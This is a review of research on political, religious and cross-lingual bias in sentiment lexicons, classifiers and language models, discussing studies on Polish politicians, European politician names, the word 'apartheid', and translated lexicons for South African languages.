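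Researchers can also score texts with two methods and read those with extreme scores. *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine* (2024) did this with Slovene news, using a lexicon and a trained model to score each paragraph. The researchers then read the 20 paragraphs with the highest and lowest scores to see which method had scored them more accurately. Reading can show that a paragraph scored low only because of its vocabulary. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence, because a trained model can learn the same associations that people put into a lexicon.

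None of these checks shows whether newspapers write about Muslims more harshly than they would about anyone else in the same situation. To find out, a researcher would need to compare coverage of similar events. The British collection begins in 1996, when the IRA bombed London and Manchester. The researcher could remove the names of both groups from the lexicons, then compare a newspaper's reports on those bombings with its reports on the 2005 London bombings by Islamists. If both sets of reports score equally low, the grim subject could explain the low scores. If the 2005 reports score clearly lower, the researcher would then read them to find which words make the difference.

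## What tests of political and liberation-movement words have found

Tests of political names go further than tests of religious words. In one, researchers retrained a sentiment classifier without the texts that mention the politicians and measured how its scores changed.

### Polish politicians and the governing party

*High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) audits a classifier that the researchers' own laboratory built. They trained it on Polish social media posts, mostly chosen for their emotional language. Twenty psychology students rated the posts, five per post. The classifier predicted their ratings well, with a correlation of 0.87.

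For the audit, the researchers chose 24 well-known politicians from polls on public trust taken in October and November 2023. They tested each name by itself and also in neutral sentences (one says the politician's favourite colour is blue) and political sentences (one calls the politician a staunch supporter of free trade). On a scale from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), the names by themselves scored between 42.3 and 56.6.

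The next table shows how far politicians from four opposition groups scored above those of United Right, the conservative coalition that was then in government. The first figure in each cell is for the original classifier, and the second is for one retrained without the posts that mention these politicians:

| Opposition group | Name alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
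| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 / 3.7 | 9.1 / 5.9 | 2.7 / 0.8 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.4 / 4.6 | 2.6 / 0.4 |
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 / 1.6 | 3.7 / 0.9 | 2.3 / 0.8 |
| The Left | 3.0 / 0.8 | 5.5 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 0.9 |

The original classifier scored every opposition group above the government in all three tests. The p-values range from 0.8% to 4.9% when party and gender are considered together, but the p-value for the names is 5.1% with party alone. The adjustment for gender also depends on only two women, Beata Szydło and Elżbieta Witek, who both belonged to United Right. The evidence for a party bias is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the p-value of 0.8% implies.

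Posts that mention the politicians made up less than 6% of the training data (459 of 7,999). Removing them shrank every gap in the table, and none of the three results remained significant. The retrained classifier isn't necessarily fair, because Third Way politicians still scored 5.9 points higher than United Right politicians in neutral sentences, and the analysis covers only 22 people, since two of the 24 never appeared in the training posts. Some relevant posts stayed in the data, including ones about the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of United Right's most prominent politician. The researchers don't recommend removal as a remedy.

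The researchers think the experiment shows that most of the bias came from the students, who rated posts about politicians in line with their own politics, and that the classifier learned to associate the difference with the names. But deleting a post removes both its wording and its rating, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. The researchers try to rule out the wording by showing that the average rating of the posts about each politician doesn't explain the party gaps. Those averages come from the students' own ratings, though, so if the students had rated posts about United Right too harshly, its politicians should have had low averages. The result therefore also counts against the researchers' explanation. A better check would be to have similar students rate the same posts with the names hidden.

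Fifteen of the 20 students later answered two questions about their politics. All of them agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish, and they split evenly on whether the government should reduce income differences. Students with these views would presumably prefer the Left to the very conservative Confederation, yet the Confederation's politicians scored higher in all three tests. The classifier seems to have separated the government from the opposition rather than the right from the left. The researchers suggest that the students disliked the government. People may also complain more about whoever is in power. Poland changed governments in December 2023, so training a classifier on later posts could show whether the low scores stayed with United Right or moved to the new governing parties.

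Inserting a politician's name changed a text's sentiment score by up to 6 points, about half a standard deviation. A shift of that size may not matter much for one post, but it would distort a study comparing how the public talks about two parties.

### 1,319 names in the same sentences

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested prompted models on a much larger scale. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. Seven language models classified the sentiment towards the named person in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, producing nearly 25 million labels.

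The researchers rejected sentences that made sense only for one person, such as one about the director of the International Monetary Fund. They wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence. Native speakers checked the Russian, Arabic and Chinese translations.

To measure how much the names affected a model, they calculated the entropy of its labels for each sentence and averaged the results:

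entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of names that received a given label. If a sentence gets the label "negative" with every name, its entropy is 0. If it gets "negative" with 90% of the names and "neutral" with 10%, its entropy is 0.47. The average entropy was above 0 for all 42 combinations of model and language, so in each combination, changing the name changed the label of at least one sentence.

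The researchers also compared average sentiment across the political spectrum, because entropy doesn't show which politicians get more positive scores. Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians tended to score above average, while right-wing and far-right politicians tended to score below it. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages.

Llama 3-70B, a model from Meta, scored far-left politicians significantly below left-wing ones in English, French and Spanish, and about the same as centre-right ones. Its scores seem to depend partly on how extreme a politician is. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave far-left politicians scores closer to those of other left-wing politicians.

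Among individuals, the negative scores were much further from zero than the positive ones. Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, Joseph Stalin −0.34, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The highest score mentioned is +0.14, for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime.

The prompt may have lowered Le Pen's score. Every prompt began with nine worked examples, one of which labelled a sentence about voters who had backed "the discourse espoused by Marine Le Pen" as "negative". The sentence hardly criticises her, so the example could have taught the models to rate her negatively. But it can't be the main reason for her low score, because she was also among the five lowest-scoring politicians in the 2026 audit by two of the same researchers, which included prompts without examples.

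Arabic was the main exception to the pattern. The smaller Llama model showed no significant bias against the far right in Arabic, but the larger one did. Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, had a clear left–right pattern in Arabic. Elbouanani and colleagues point out that much of its training data was translated from languages such as English, which may have carried the associations over.

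GPT-4o-mini also weakly favoured left-wing over far-right politicians in Arabic, although it gave its lowest scores to the ordinary right. Its English and Chinese results are less reliable because the paper prints identical p-values for both, and one set is probably a copying error.

Larger models showed stronger political patterns than smaller ones from the same family, and their labels were more consistent across languages. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more of the associations in their training text. The larger models were also generally better at the task, so a company that chooses a model for accuracy may also get a stronger political bias.

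As a remedy, the researchers replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country. This made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. It also removed most of the left–right pattern. The fictional people had the same gender and nationality as the real ones, so those traits can't have been the pattern's main cause.

The fictional names had small biases of their own. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. Three of the ten lowest-scoring names began with "Vladimir". Vladimir Antonov and János Sárközi tied for the lowest score, −0.057. Sárközi's surname resembles that of the former French president Nicolas Sarkozy, so a model can apparently still associate an invented name with a real person. Anyone who uses this remedy should test the replacement names first.

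### Politicians and countries in the 2026 audit

The later audit compared each name's score with the average score for all names in the same sentence. For politicians, Elbouanani and colleagues combined sentiment with three other tasks, in which the models judged leadership, policy intentions and misconduct.

Politicians from the centre to the left again scored higher on average (+0.040) than those on the right and far right (−0.052). The gap between women (+0.075) and men (−0.019) was about as large. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had the highest score (+0.55), and Donald Trump had the lowest (−0.87).

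Results differed across the four tasks. For policy intentions, models were especially likely to attribute populism or lobbying to far-right politicians, who averaged −0.131. For leadership, however, the far right scored slightly above everyone else, at +0.017 compared with −0.003. The models do not rate these politicians lower in every respect, and a test of one task can't show how a model will behave in another.

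Scores differed more between countries than between political camps. Western industrialised countries averaged +0.277, and countries of the Global South averaged −0.053. Sweden scored highest (+0.62), while the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and North Korea (−1.26) scored lowest. Israel scored above average in three of the four country tasks but averaged −0.427 in the task on breaches of international law, a difference that an overall score would hide.

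Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the average size of the bias scores from 0.432 to 0.346 but did not change which groups did better. The paper gives the same two figures for how much scores vary between languages, so at least one pair may be a mistake. Larger models again had larger biases (0.105 compared with 0.076), and newer Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had slightly larger biases than older ones of the same size.

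A user can also introduce a political slant by telling the model to play a political role. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that sentiment labels agreed best with the reference judgements when a model had no political role or a centrist one.

Prompting in Russian or Chinese did not reverse the preference for Western countries. The average absolute bias score was 0.203 in English, 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models were fairer in Russian and Chinese, because if a model understands a language less well and its answers vary more at random, a name's scores will average out closer to zero.

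Russian names did not score higher in Russian either, averaging −0.031 compared with 0.001 in English. The paper reports that Chinese names likewise scored lower in Chinese, but it prints the two averages (0.021 and −0.054) in an order that implies the opposite. All the sentences were translated from English, so the audit can't show how the models would score news written by Russian or Chinese journalists.

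### Bias or knowledge of the record

Heinrich Himmler, who scored −0.55 in the 2025 test, organised the murder of millions of people, so a model that associates his name with evil has learned something true. One could argue that the low scores of some living politicians with criminal convictions or a history of racist remarks also reflect facts about them rather than bias.

The researchers reply that the sentence already determines the answer. In one sentence from the 2026 audit, for example, financial disclosures reveal X's undisclosed business ties, which are a conflict of interest whether X is admired or despised.

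This reply is mostly convincing for sentiment analysis, because a neutral sentence about Himmler is still neutral even though his crimes are a good reason to condemn him.

However, the reply works only if the test sentences settle the answer on their own. In one sentence that the researchers accepted for the 2025 test, somebody recommends that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties. If Ardern replaces Mussolini, the recommendation becomes so strange that a reader might suspect satire, so judging the sentence requires knowing who the people are. In the 2026 paper, Elbouanani and colleagues concede that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

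The models were usually slightly more accurate when fictional names replaced politicians' real ones. Accuracy should have fallen if information about a politician's record had helped the models interpret the sentences, so the real names seem to have misled them more often than they helped. But the researchers had picked sentences that made sense with any name, so the same may not hold for ordinary news.

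Knowledge of people's records also can't explain every gap in scores, because some of the people were invented. These include Vladimir Antonov and the women who scored above the invented men.

### "Apartheid" in a sentiment lexicon

Direct tests of liberation movements are much rarer than tests of politicians. Neither of the two large tests reports scores for the African National Congress (ANC), the Palestine Liberation Organization or Black Lives Matter, or for the phrase "freedom fighter". The closest results are for a few individuals. Fannie Lou Hamer, an American civil rights activist, scored +0.12 in the first test, and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny scored +0.50 in the second. High scores for two widely admired people are weak evidence of how a model treats a movement that divides opinion.

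The best-documented problem involves the word that names what a movement fought against. *Employing sentiment analysis for gauging perceptions of minorities in multicultural societies* (Kotzé and Senekal, 2018) studied tweets about Orania, a small South African town. Afrikaners, who are white and mostly descend from early European settlers, bought the abandoned town in 1991 to preserve their culture and language. Many other South Africans see it as a racist remnant of apartheid, the system of white minority rule that ended in 1994.

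Kotzé and Senekal collected 7,192 relevant tweets in English and scored them with the NRC Hashtag Sentiment Lexicon, which a program had compiled from tweets with hashtags such as #amazing and #terrible. These are its scores for three words that often appear in tweets about Orania:

| Word | Score | Occurrences in the tweets |
|---|---|---|
| apartheid | −4.999 | 268 |
| racists | −2.699 | 95 |
| racist | −1.377 | 112 |

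"Apartheid" has a score more than three times as negative as that of "racist" in this lexicon. If the scores are base-2 logarithms, as is usual for such lists, −5 means that the word was 32 times as frequent in negative tweets as in positive ones. A very low score is understandable, because people rarely write about apartheid with positive hashtags such as #amazing.

This score becomes a problem when a program uses it to infer a writer's opinion. Kotzé and Senekal's program averaged the scores of all the words it recognised and treated any result below zero as negative. A tweet containing "apartheid" (−5) and nine mildly positive words (+0.5 each) would average (4.5 − 5)/10 = −0.05, so the program would count the whole tweet as negative.

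The program reversed a word's score after "not", "no" or "never", but not after "the end of". A tweet that welcomes the end of apartheid therefore gets the full negative score for "apartheid". In *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018) describe a tweet that sentiment analysis labelled as negative, although it only offered to explain what Orania is and how it "was established after the end of apartheid". They found that many freely available lexicons give "apartheid" a negative score, even though the word is common in neutral political debate in South Africa. Kotzé worked on both studies and they use the same tweets, so neither independently confirms the other.

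Kotzé and Senekal's program labelled 50% of the tweets as negative, or 64% without retweets. The three words in the table may account for a substantial part of the total negativity, as Kotzé and Senekal say, but they can't explain most of the negative labels. The words occur 475 times, so they appear in at most 7% of the tweets, or 18% if the count covers only the 2,649 tweets that were not retweets. The other negative labels must come from real hostility towards Orania or from other words with misleading scores.

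The program also made many errors on ordinary text. On a set of general tweets, half positive and half negative, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the tweets about Orania with the lowest scores were actually positive, and some very hostile ones did not score low enough. Kotzé and Senekal acknowledge both problems. Their conclusion that most tweets criticised Orania is plausible, since they also read the most popular ones, but the percentages are unreliable.

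De Smedt and colleagues add that tweets defending Orania were negative less often than tweets attacking it. This may be a real difference in tone, but people who attack the town probably also mention apartheid and racism more often, and the lexicon lowers a tweet's score for each mention. A researcher could conclude from such scores that the opponents of racism are the angrier side, when part of the difference comes from their subject.

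The case also weakens a recommendation in the Polish study, which proposes lexicons as an ideologically neutral alternative to trained classifiers because their entries are emotional words without political content. "Apartheid" is a political word, and the main party in Poland's governing coalition has "justice" in its name. The study's argument that lexicons are easier to check is stronger, since only an audit revealed the Polish classifier's bias.

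### What such errors could do to a protest movement

In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iranian police, who had detained her for allegedly breaking the country's dress code. Protests followed across Iran. *A Silent Voice* (2024), by Jafari, Farsouni Nezhad and colleagues, compared how people wrote about the protests in about 1.4 million Persian tweets and 317,000 English ones from the next three months. The researchers used a program to group the tweets by topic, then examined the two most important topics in each language, separately for the first and second halves of the period.

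The English tweets mainly described repression to the outside world. They reported arrests, internet shutdowns and later executions, and called for sanctions against Iranian officials. The Persian tweets were more about solidarity, the courage of women and girls, and the need to continue the struggle. According to Jafari and colleagues, most of the tweets in both languages probably came from supporters of the protests.

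Sentiment scores could easily make these two groups of supporters appear to disagree. A program that adds up AFINN's word scores gives +2 to "Solidarity with the struggle for freedom" and −4 to "They oppressed the protesters", though the same person could have written both. If English tweets contain more sentences of the second kind, a careless analyst might report that the protests had less support abroad than in Iran.

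Changes in sentiment scores over time could mislead in the same way. When the government began executing protesters, more tweets would have mentioned death, so the average score could have fallen even if support for the movement was growing. An official's statement that calm had returned to the streets might have received a positive score.

Jafari and colleagues used a multilingual classifier trained for Twitter rather than AFINN. It takes account of a word's context, so it may avoid some of these errors. But they report no check of its accuracy on their Persian or English tweets, so it is unclear how many errors remain. They also deleted all hashtags before the analysis, which prevents the movement's name from affecting the scores but also removes slogans that could have shown which side a writer was on.

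A few hundred tweets would be enough for a check. Persian and English speakers could judge separately whether each tweet describes something bad and whether its writer supports the protesters. Comparing the classifier's scores with each set of judgments would show which one it measures.

### Why the vocabulary of struggle is a hard case

Most sensitive words name one thing, such as a building ("mosque") or a political group ("conservatives"), so a tester can at least ask whether the score for that thing is fair. The vocabulary of liberation movements, however, usually involves both an injustice and the resistance to it. "Liberation" implies that somebody is not free, "uprising" implies a power to rise against, and "anti-apartheid activist" contains the word "apartheid".

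"Struggle" can express both disapproval of an injustice and approval of the people who resist it, but a single sentiment score can't represent both. A low score penalises the movement, while a high one makes the hardship sound pleasant. A neutral score avoids both errors but discards the feeling that the word was meant to express.

Measuring sentiment towards a particular target, as the two large tests of politicians did, solves part of this problem. For example, "Apartheid was a crime" is negative towards apartheid but not towards the ANC. A prompted model can rate the sentiment towards each separately, but a simple lexicon can't, because it adds up word scores without recording what the words refer to.

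Even then, the name of a movement can mean different things at different times. The ANC was a banned organisation until 1990 and became the governing party in 1994. Complaints about power cuts or corruption under an ANC government are unrelated to the fight against apartheid, but they can lower the score of the name "ANC". The Polish results, in which the governing coalition scored below every opposition group, suggest this could happen. A classifier trained on recent news could then give a low score to the ANC in a history of the 1960s.

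A direct test would have to separate the effect of a movement's name from the effect of the injustice it opposes. One way is to vary both in otherwise identical sentences. The scores in this example are invented:

| | … campaigned against apartheid | … campaigned against potholes |
|---|---|---|
| The ANC … | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| The teachers' union … | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The ANC scores lower than the union by 0.1 in the first column and 0.2 in the second, so its name lowers the score by 0.15 on average. The word "apartheid" lowers the score by 0.3 in the first row and 0.4 in the second, an average of 0.35. In this example, the ANC's low score in the first sentence comes mostly from the word for the injustice it opposed, and less from its own name.

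None of the four sentences criticises the organisation it mentions. Most readers would think better of an organisation that had campaigned against apartheid than of one that had campaigned against potholes, so the scores in the first column should be at least as high as those in the second. A tester would need many such sentences and several movements, including some that still have many supporters and many opponents. Annotators from both sides should also confirm that the sentences express no opinion about the movement, because people who remember its bombings may find even "campaigned" too favourable.

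## What changes from one language to another

South Africans write about apartheid and the ANC in Zulu, Afrikaans, Sepedi and several other languages, but most sentiment lexicons and labelled texts are in English. Developers therefore translate an existing lexicon, train a classifier on labelled texts in one language and use it in another, or run a single multilingual model on texts in every language. Each method can change a word's score for reasons unrelated to how speakers use the word.

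Borrowed sentiment lexicons work to a degree. In *Zero-shot Sentiment Analysis in Low-Resource Languages Using a Multilingual Sentiment Lexicon*, Koto, Beck and colleagues pretrained models with lexicons in many languages and no labelled sentences. These models did better than models trained on English sentiment data in tests that included 25 low-resource languages. A borrowed lexicon can therefore be useful on average even if many of its entries are wrong, but anyone checking how a system treats a particular religion needs the entries for that religion to be right.

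### Copying a lexicon through translation

Researchers at the University of Pretoria started with a list of words in French and Ciluba, a language of the Democratic Republic of Congo, with scores from −9 to +9, and extended it to South African languages. Malinga, Lupanda and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Sentiment Lexicon for Low-Resource Language Translation using Large Languages Models*, describe an early version with just over 3,000 entries. None of the researchers spoke French or Ciluba, so they asked ChatGPT to find errors in the French words. They used Google Translate to translate the corrected French into English, added 250 common English words, and translated the English into Afrikaans, Sepedi and Zulu. Those who spoke these languages corrected the translations. Every translation of a word kept the same score, and the researchers don't describe checking whether the original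 scores made sense.

Nkongolo, Vorster and colleagues (2025), in *TriLex*, extended a larger version, which had 6,646 entries after they removed duplicates. These are some of the entries they print:

| Ciluba | French | English translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| binsonji | larmes | tears | +7 |
| bilamba | habits | clothes | +8 |
| biluatu | vêtements | clothes | −1 |
| buela | entre | between | +7 |
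| akajilula | réarrange | rear range | +1 |
| buloba | terre | earth | −1 |

Translation caused some of the errors. French "entre" can mean "enters" or "between", and Google Translate used the wrong meaning, so the Afrikaans column has "tussen" ("between"). "Rearrange" was split into "rear range" and translated into Afrikaans as "grootafstand", roughly "great distance". Two words for clothes were separate entries in Ciluba and French but became the same word in English, Zulu, Afrikaans and Sepedi, leaving that word with two contradictory scores.

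Translation can't explain the original score of +7 for tears. The 20 entries that Nkongolo and colleagues print are in alphabetical order of the Ciluba words. Apart from two scores of −1, their scores run 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7. Scores based on people's feelings about the words would be unlikely to follow the alphabet so closely, so whoever made the original list may have filled in many of them by some other rule.

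When a word had two scores, Malinga and colleagues either averaged them or took the more extreme one. The two entries above for "clothes" would become +3.5 or +8, so the negative score disappears either way. Bad entries also affected a classifier that the researchers trained on sentences labelled using the lexicon. It classified "earth" as negative, with a confidence of 0.93, in a sentence saying that earth is the third planet from the sun.

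In Malinga and colleagues' Zulu examples, a program adds up the scores of the words in each sentence. "Uphatha kabi abantu" means "you treat people badly". The lexicon gives +5 to "treat", −5 to "badly" and +2.75 to "people", so the sentence scores +2.75. A sentence meaning "you like bad things" scores +12 because its word for "bad" counts as 0. The corresponding Sepedi words score −9. Zulu verbs can also include the subject and object, and the lexicon treats each form as a separate word. "Uthanda" (you love) scores +9, "umuthanda" (you love him or her) scores −3, and "ngiyabathanda" (I love them) scores 0. Malinga and colleagues still describe the program's labels for the Zulu sentences as correct.

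The researchers wondered whether one score could suit every language, so they had ChatGPT produce separate scores for each. The scores for French, English, Afrikaans and Sepedi had correlations of 0.98 or more, and the correlation between French and Zulu was slightly lower. These correlations may not mean that the words carry the same sentiment in all these languages, because ChatGPT had been given the whole lexicon, apparently with the old scores in it, and may have copied most of them.

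Nkongolo and colleagues added a check of the lexicon against real Zulu text, though this check also depends on English. They translated Zulu sentences with Google Translate, labelled the English versions with a ready-made English sentiment tool, and gave those labels to the original Zulu sentences. They then counted how often each Zulu word occurred in positive and negative sentences, using a version of the co-occurrence formula described earlier. Where the result contradicted the lexicon, they used Google's Gemini model to assign a new score.

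The counts are tiny. The English meanings in this table are approximate:

| Zulu words | Meaning | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abadala, bethi | elders, saying | 2 | 1 | 1 | negative |
| ekubhebhethekiseni, udweshu | in fuelling, conflict | 1 | 1 | 2 | positive |
| chaza, isizathu | explain, reason | 1 | 1 | 4 | positive |

"Elders" was classified as negative because two of its four occurrences were in sentences labelled negative. If neutral words were equally likely to appear in all three kinds of sentence, about half of those with only four occurrences would get a positive or negative label by chance. In another row of the same table, a pair with one negative and two positive occurrences is labelled "positive" but has an association score of −1, although the counts give +1.

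It is unclear how much of this anyone checked. The paper states that native speakers verified all the South African translations, but its limitations section says that the team didn't speak every language and relied on spot checks. The reported accuracy doesn't show whether the lexicon is right either. Nkongolo and colleagues trained models on 80% of the lexicon and tested them on the other 20%, so a high result means that a model has learned to reproduce the list, and a model would score lower for calling "tears" negative.

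Neither paper prints a religious or political entry, so these examples are inferences about what this process could do to one. French "militant" usually means an activist. If Google Translate left it as "militant" in English, a Zulu word for an armed fighter could get the score meant for an activist. French "culte" usually means worship, but a careless translation would turn it into "cult". Two words for a place of worship could be merged into one, as the words for clothes were. If "church" got +8 and "mosque" got −1, the same nine-point gap would appear in every language in the lexicon. A tester who found it in Zulu, Sepedi and Afrikaans might mistake one copied gap for three separate findings.

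### Training in one language and scoring another

Cross-lingual transfer applies a sentiment model trained in one language to another without translating word by word. The model first learns from unlabelled text in many languages, which leads it to give similar vectors to words with similar meanings. Developers then train it on labelled English reviews and use it on Japanese, for example, without any labelled Japanese sentences.

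Researchers needed tests in other languages to find out whether this imports bias. For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to adapt Kiritchenko and Mohammad's English sentence patterns to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish. Translation alone was not enough because, for example, Spanish expresses some emotions only with "to be" and others only with "to have", and German articles change with gender and case. Including the English originals, the tests have 2,880 to 4,928 matched pairs per language for gender and 2,004 to 6,360 for race or migration, which the Chinese test doesn't cover.

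The groups tested differ by language. The German sentences mention Turks, Arabs, Muslims, Roma and others, the Japanese ones mention groups such as Koreans and Okinawans, and the Spanish ones use first names associated with migrants. This makes each test relevant to its own country but limits comparisons between languages. The researchers found that English classifiers tended to be less biased than the others, but the English test compares African American with European American names, which doesn't measure the same thing as testing how a German classifier treats the word "Turk".

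The comparison terms also aren't strict control words. In German, the counterpart of "dem Türken" (the Turk) is "ihm" (him), so a lower score could come from hostility to Turks or from naming any nationality. A sentence about a Swede would help to tell which. "Muslim" is one of many terms in the German test, and neither study reports a separate result for it.

*Bias Beyond English* looked only at training within one language. Simple classifiers without pretraining were the most biased in every language, and pretraining on text in the same language reduced the bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, then tested what happens when the pretraining or the labels come from elsewhere. They compared three set-ups:

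| Set-up | Unlabelled text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single-language | The language being tested | 200,000 in the same language |
| Mixed | Many languages | 200,000 in the language being tested |
| Transfer | Many languages | More than 2 million in English |

The researchers use the mixed set-up to find the cause of any increase in bias. An increase from the single-language to the mixed set-up comes from the multilingual pretraining, and an increase from the mixed to the transfer set-up comes from the English reviews. They trained each model five times and took the majority vote because bias varied a lot between runs even when accuracy didn't.

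This is how the average bias of the transfer models compared with that of the single-language models:

| Language | Gender | Race or migration |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Higher | About the same |
| Chinese | Higher | Not tested |
| English | Higher | About the same |
| German | About the same | Higher |
| Spanish | About the same | Higher |

Transfer increased one kind of bias in every language and did not clearly reduce any, although the transfer models were trained on ten times as many reviews. Multilingual pretraining caused the increase more often than the English reviews did. The English reviews had their largest effects on gender bias in Chinese and bias about migrants in Spanish.

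The largest single jump was in German, where the classifier with multilingual pretraining and German reviews often gave the most negative label to sentences about minorities. Training on English reviews instead made this less severe, so the English labels can't have caused it. The researchers looked for an explanation and didn't find one, so this case is a poor basis for a theory of how prejudice transfers between languages.

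Apart from the jump in German, multilingual pretraining changed gender bias more than racial bias. But the direction of racial bias was more consistent, as no model, on average, scored minorities above the majority. The direction of gender bias varied, and the Japanese transfer model, for example, scored sentences about men lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted that transfer would increase gender bias in languages whose grammar marks gender little (Japanese, Chinese and English) and reduce it in those that mark it a lot (German and Spanish), because a multilingual model mixes the two kinds of language. Gender bias changed in the predicted direction in all five languages, but the decreases in German and Spanish were small and uncertain, so the support comes mainly from the other three.

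The averages also did not show that the kind of error changed. The single-language and transfer versions of the Chinese classifier had biases of about the same size, in opposite directions. When the gender changed, the single-language version usually moved a label by one step, but the transfer version often moved it from very positive to very negative.

These models were from the BERT family, had at most a few hundred million parameters, and were trained on Amazon reviews, so the results may not hold for large prompted models. The results fit Levy and colleagues' finding that training on labels in several languages widened the differences between belief groups.

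If some local labels exist, it seems best to use them and treat other languages as a supplement. Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, trained classifiers to recognise how a writer feels about the subject of a verb. These are their F1 scores, out of 100:

| Training | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| English labels only | 38.9 | 43.6 |
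| Labels in the same language | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| Labels in all three languages | 51.8 | 47.7 |
| Sentences translated into English, then scored | 21.1 | 18.9 |

Translating the text before classifying it did much worse than any other approach. This test measured accuracy rather than bias, but a classifier that performs this badly in a language can't be relied on to treat groups fairly in it.

### One model for every language

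A company may prefer to run one ready-made multilingual model on all the text it collects. In *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested whether such models give a sentence and its translation the same score. They ran four public models on 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations, then converted the results to a scale from −1 to 1. They counted a pair as reversed if one version scored above 0.1 and the other below −0.1.

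| Model | Reversed pairs | Average size of the difference | English minus Bengali | Extra difference in formal Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 3.6% | 0.276 | +0.057 | 8% |
| Tabularis | 8.6% | 0.200 | +0.002 | 48% |
| IndicBERT | 20.0% | 0.375 | +0.106 | 57% |
| mDistilBERT | 28.7% | 0.417 | −0.066 | 20% |

XLM-T is a large model trained on social media. IndicBERT specialises in Indian languages, but this evidently didn't prevent reversals. Tabularis and mDistilBERT are both compressed models, but Tabularis had extra training on synthetic text in many languages. Compression alone didn't determine the number of reversals.

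The worst cases are plain errors. mDistilBERT scored "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" at −0.981 in English and +0.533 in Bengali. One less clear case is a sentence explaining that a certain pass in football is called the killer ball, which IndicBERT scored at +0.665 in English and −0.806 in Bengali. Both scores are wrong because the sentence expresses no feeling.

The second example shows a weakness in the comparison, because the four models have different sets of labels. A model with only "positive" and "negative" must label even a neutral sentence as one or the other. Its score is its confidence in that label, which is at least 0.5, so every disagreement between the two languages counts as a reversal. A model with a neutral label can avoid this. IndicBERT's results look like those of a two-label model, because 58% of its pairs had almost identical scores while a fifth were reversed.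 Lia and Roy Dipta also had no human judgements of the sentences, so the reversal rate measures inconsistency and doesn't show which language the model got wrong.

The direction of the error depended on the model. On average, IndicBERT gave Bengali lower sentiment scores than English, and mDistilBERT gave it higher ones. A moderation filter built on IndicBERT would tend to be harsher on Bengali speakers, while one built on mDistilBERT would tend to miss abuse in Bengali.

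Lia and Roy Dipta found that all four models they tested were less consistent with Sadhu, the formal literary style of Bengali, than with Cholito, the everyday one. They suggest that the training data, mostly from the web, contains little formal text. This could matter for sensitive words because a lot of older religious and political writing is in Sadhu, but they didn't test religious or political sentences separately.

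Reversals can also make a biased model look fair. Suppose a model scores sentences about mosques 0.20 lower than sentences about libraries in English, and would do the same in Bengali if it understood Bengali equally well. Now suppose that it reverses the sign of a share f of its Bengali scores, regardless of the subject. The average gap becomes:

Bengali gap = English gap × (1 − 2f)

If all of mDistilBERT's reversals were errors in Bengali, f would be 0.287 and the gap would shrink from −0.20 to about −0.09. The model would then seem less than half as biased in Bengali only because it makes more mistakes there.

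### When a difference between languages is fair

Some differences in sentiment scores between languages may be correct, because speakers of two languages can feel differently about words with the same dictionary meaning. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez give the example of "foreigner", which translates into Japanese as *gaijin*, a word with a more negative feel. Japanese also has the more formal *gaikokujin*, so a writer who chooses *gaijin* may be expressing an attitude. A system that gives the sentence a slightly lower score may therefore be right, while one that copied the score of "foreigner" would miss the difference.

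Speakers can't easily avoid some words, such as the word for "Muslim". If people in one country think worse of Muslims than people in another, the word may well have a worse connotation there. A lexicon meant to record connotations should then give the word a different score in each language, but a program that scores texts should still treat "A Muslim opened a shop" as neutral in both.

For ordinary vocabulary, such differences seem to be modest. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, took lists of words that people had rated in Polish (4,905 words), English (13,915) and French (1,031). The ratings covered valence, arousal (how stirring a word is) and, except in French, dominance (how much control it suggests). Using word embeddings that place all three languages in one space, the researchers found the direction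 in which each kind of rating rises. They then measured the angle between the directions in two languages by its cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the 95% intervals:

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | – |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | – |

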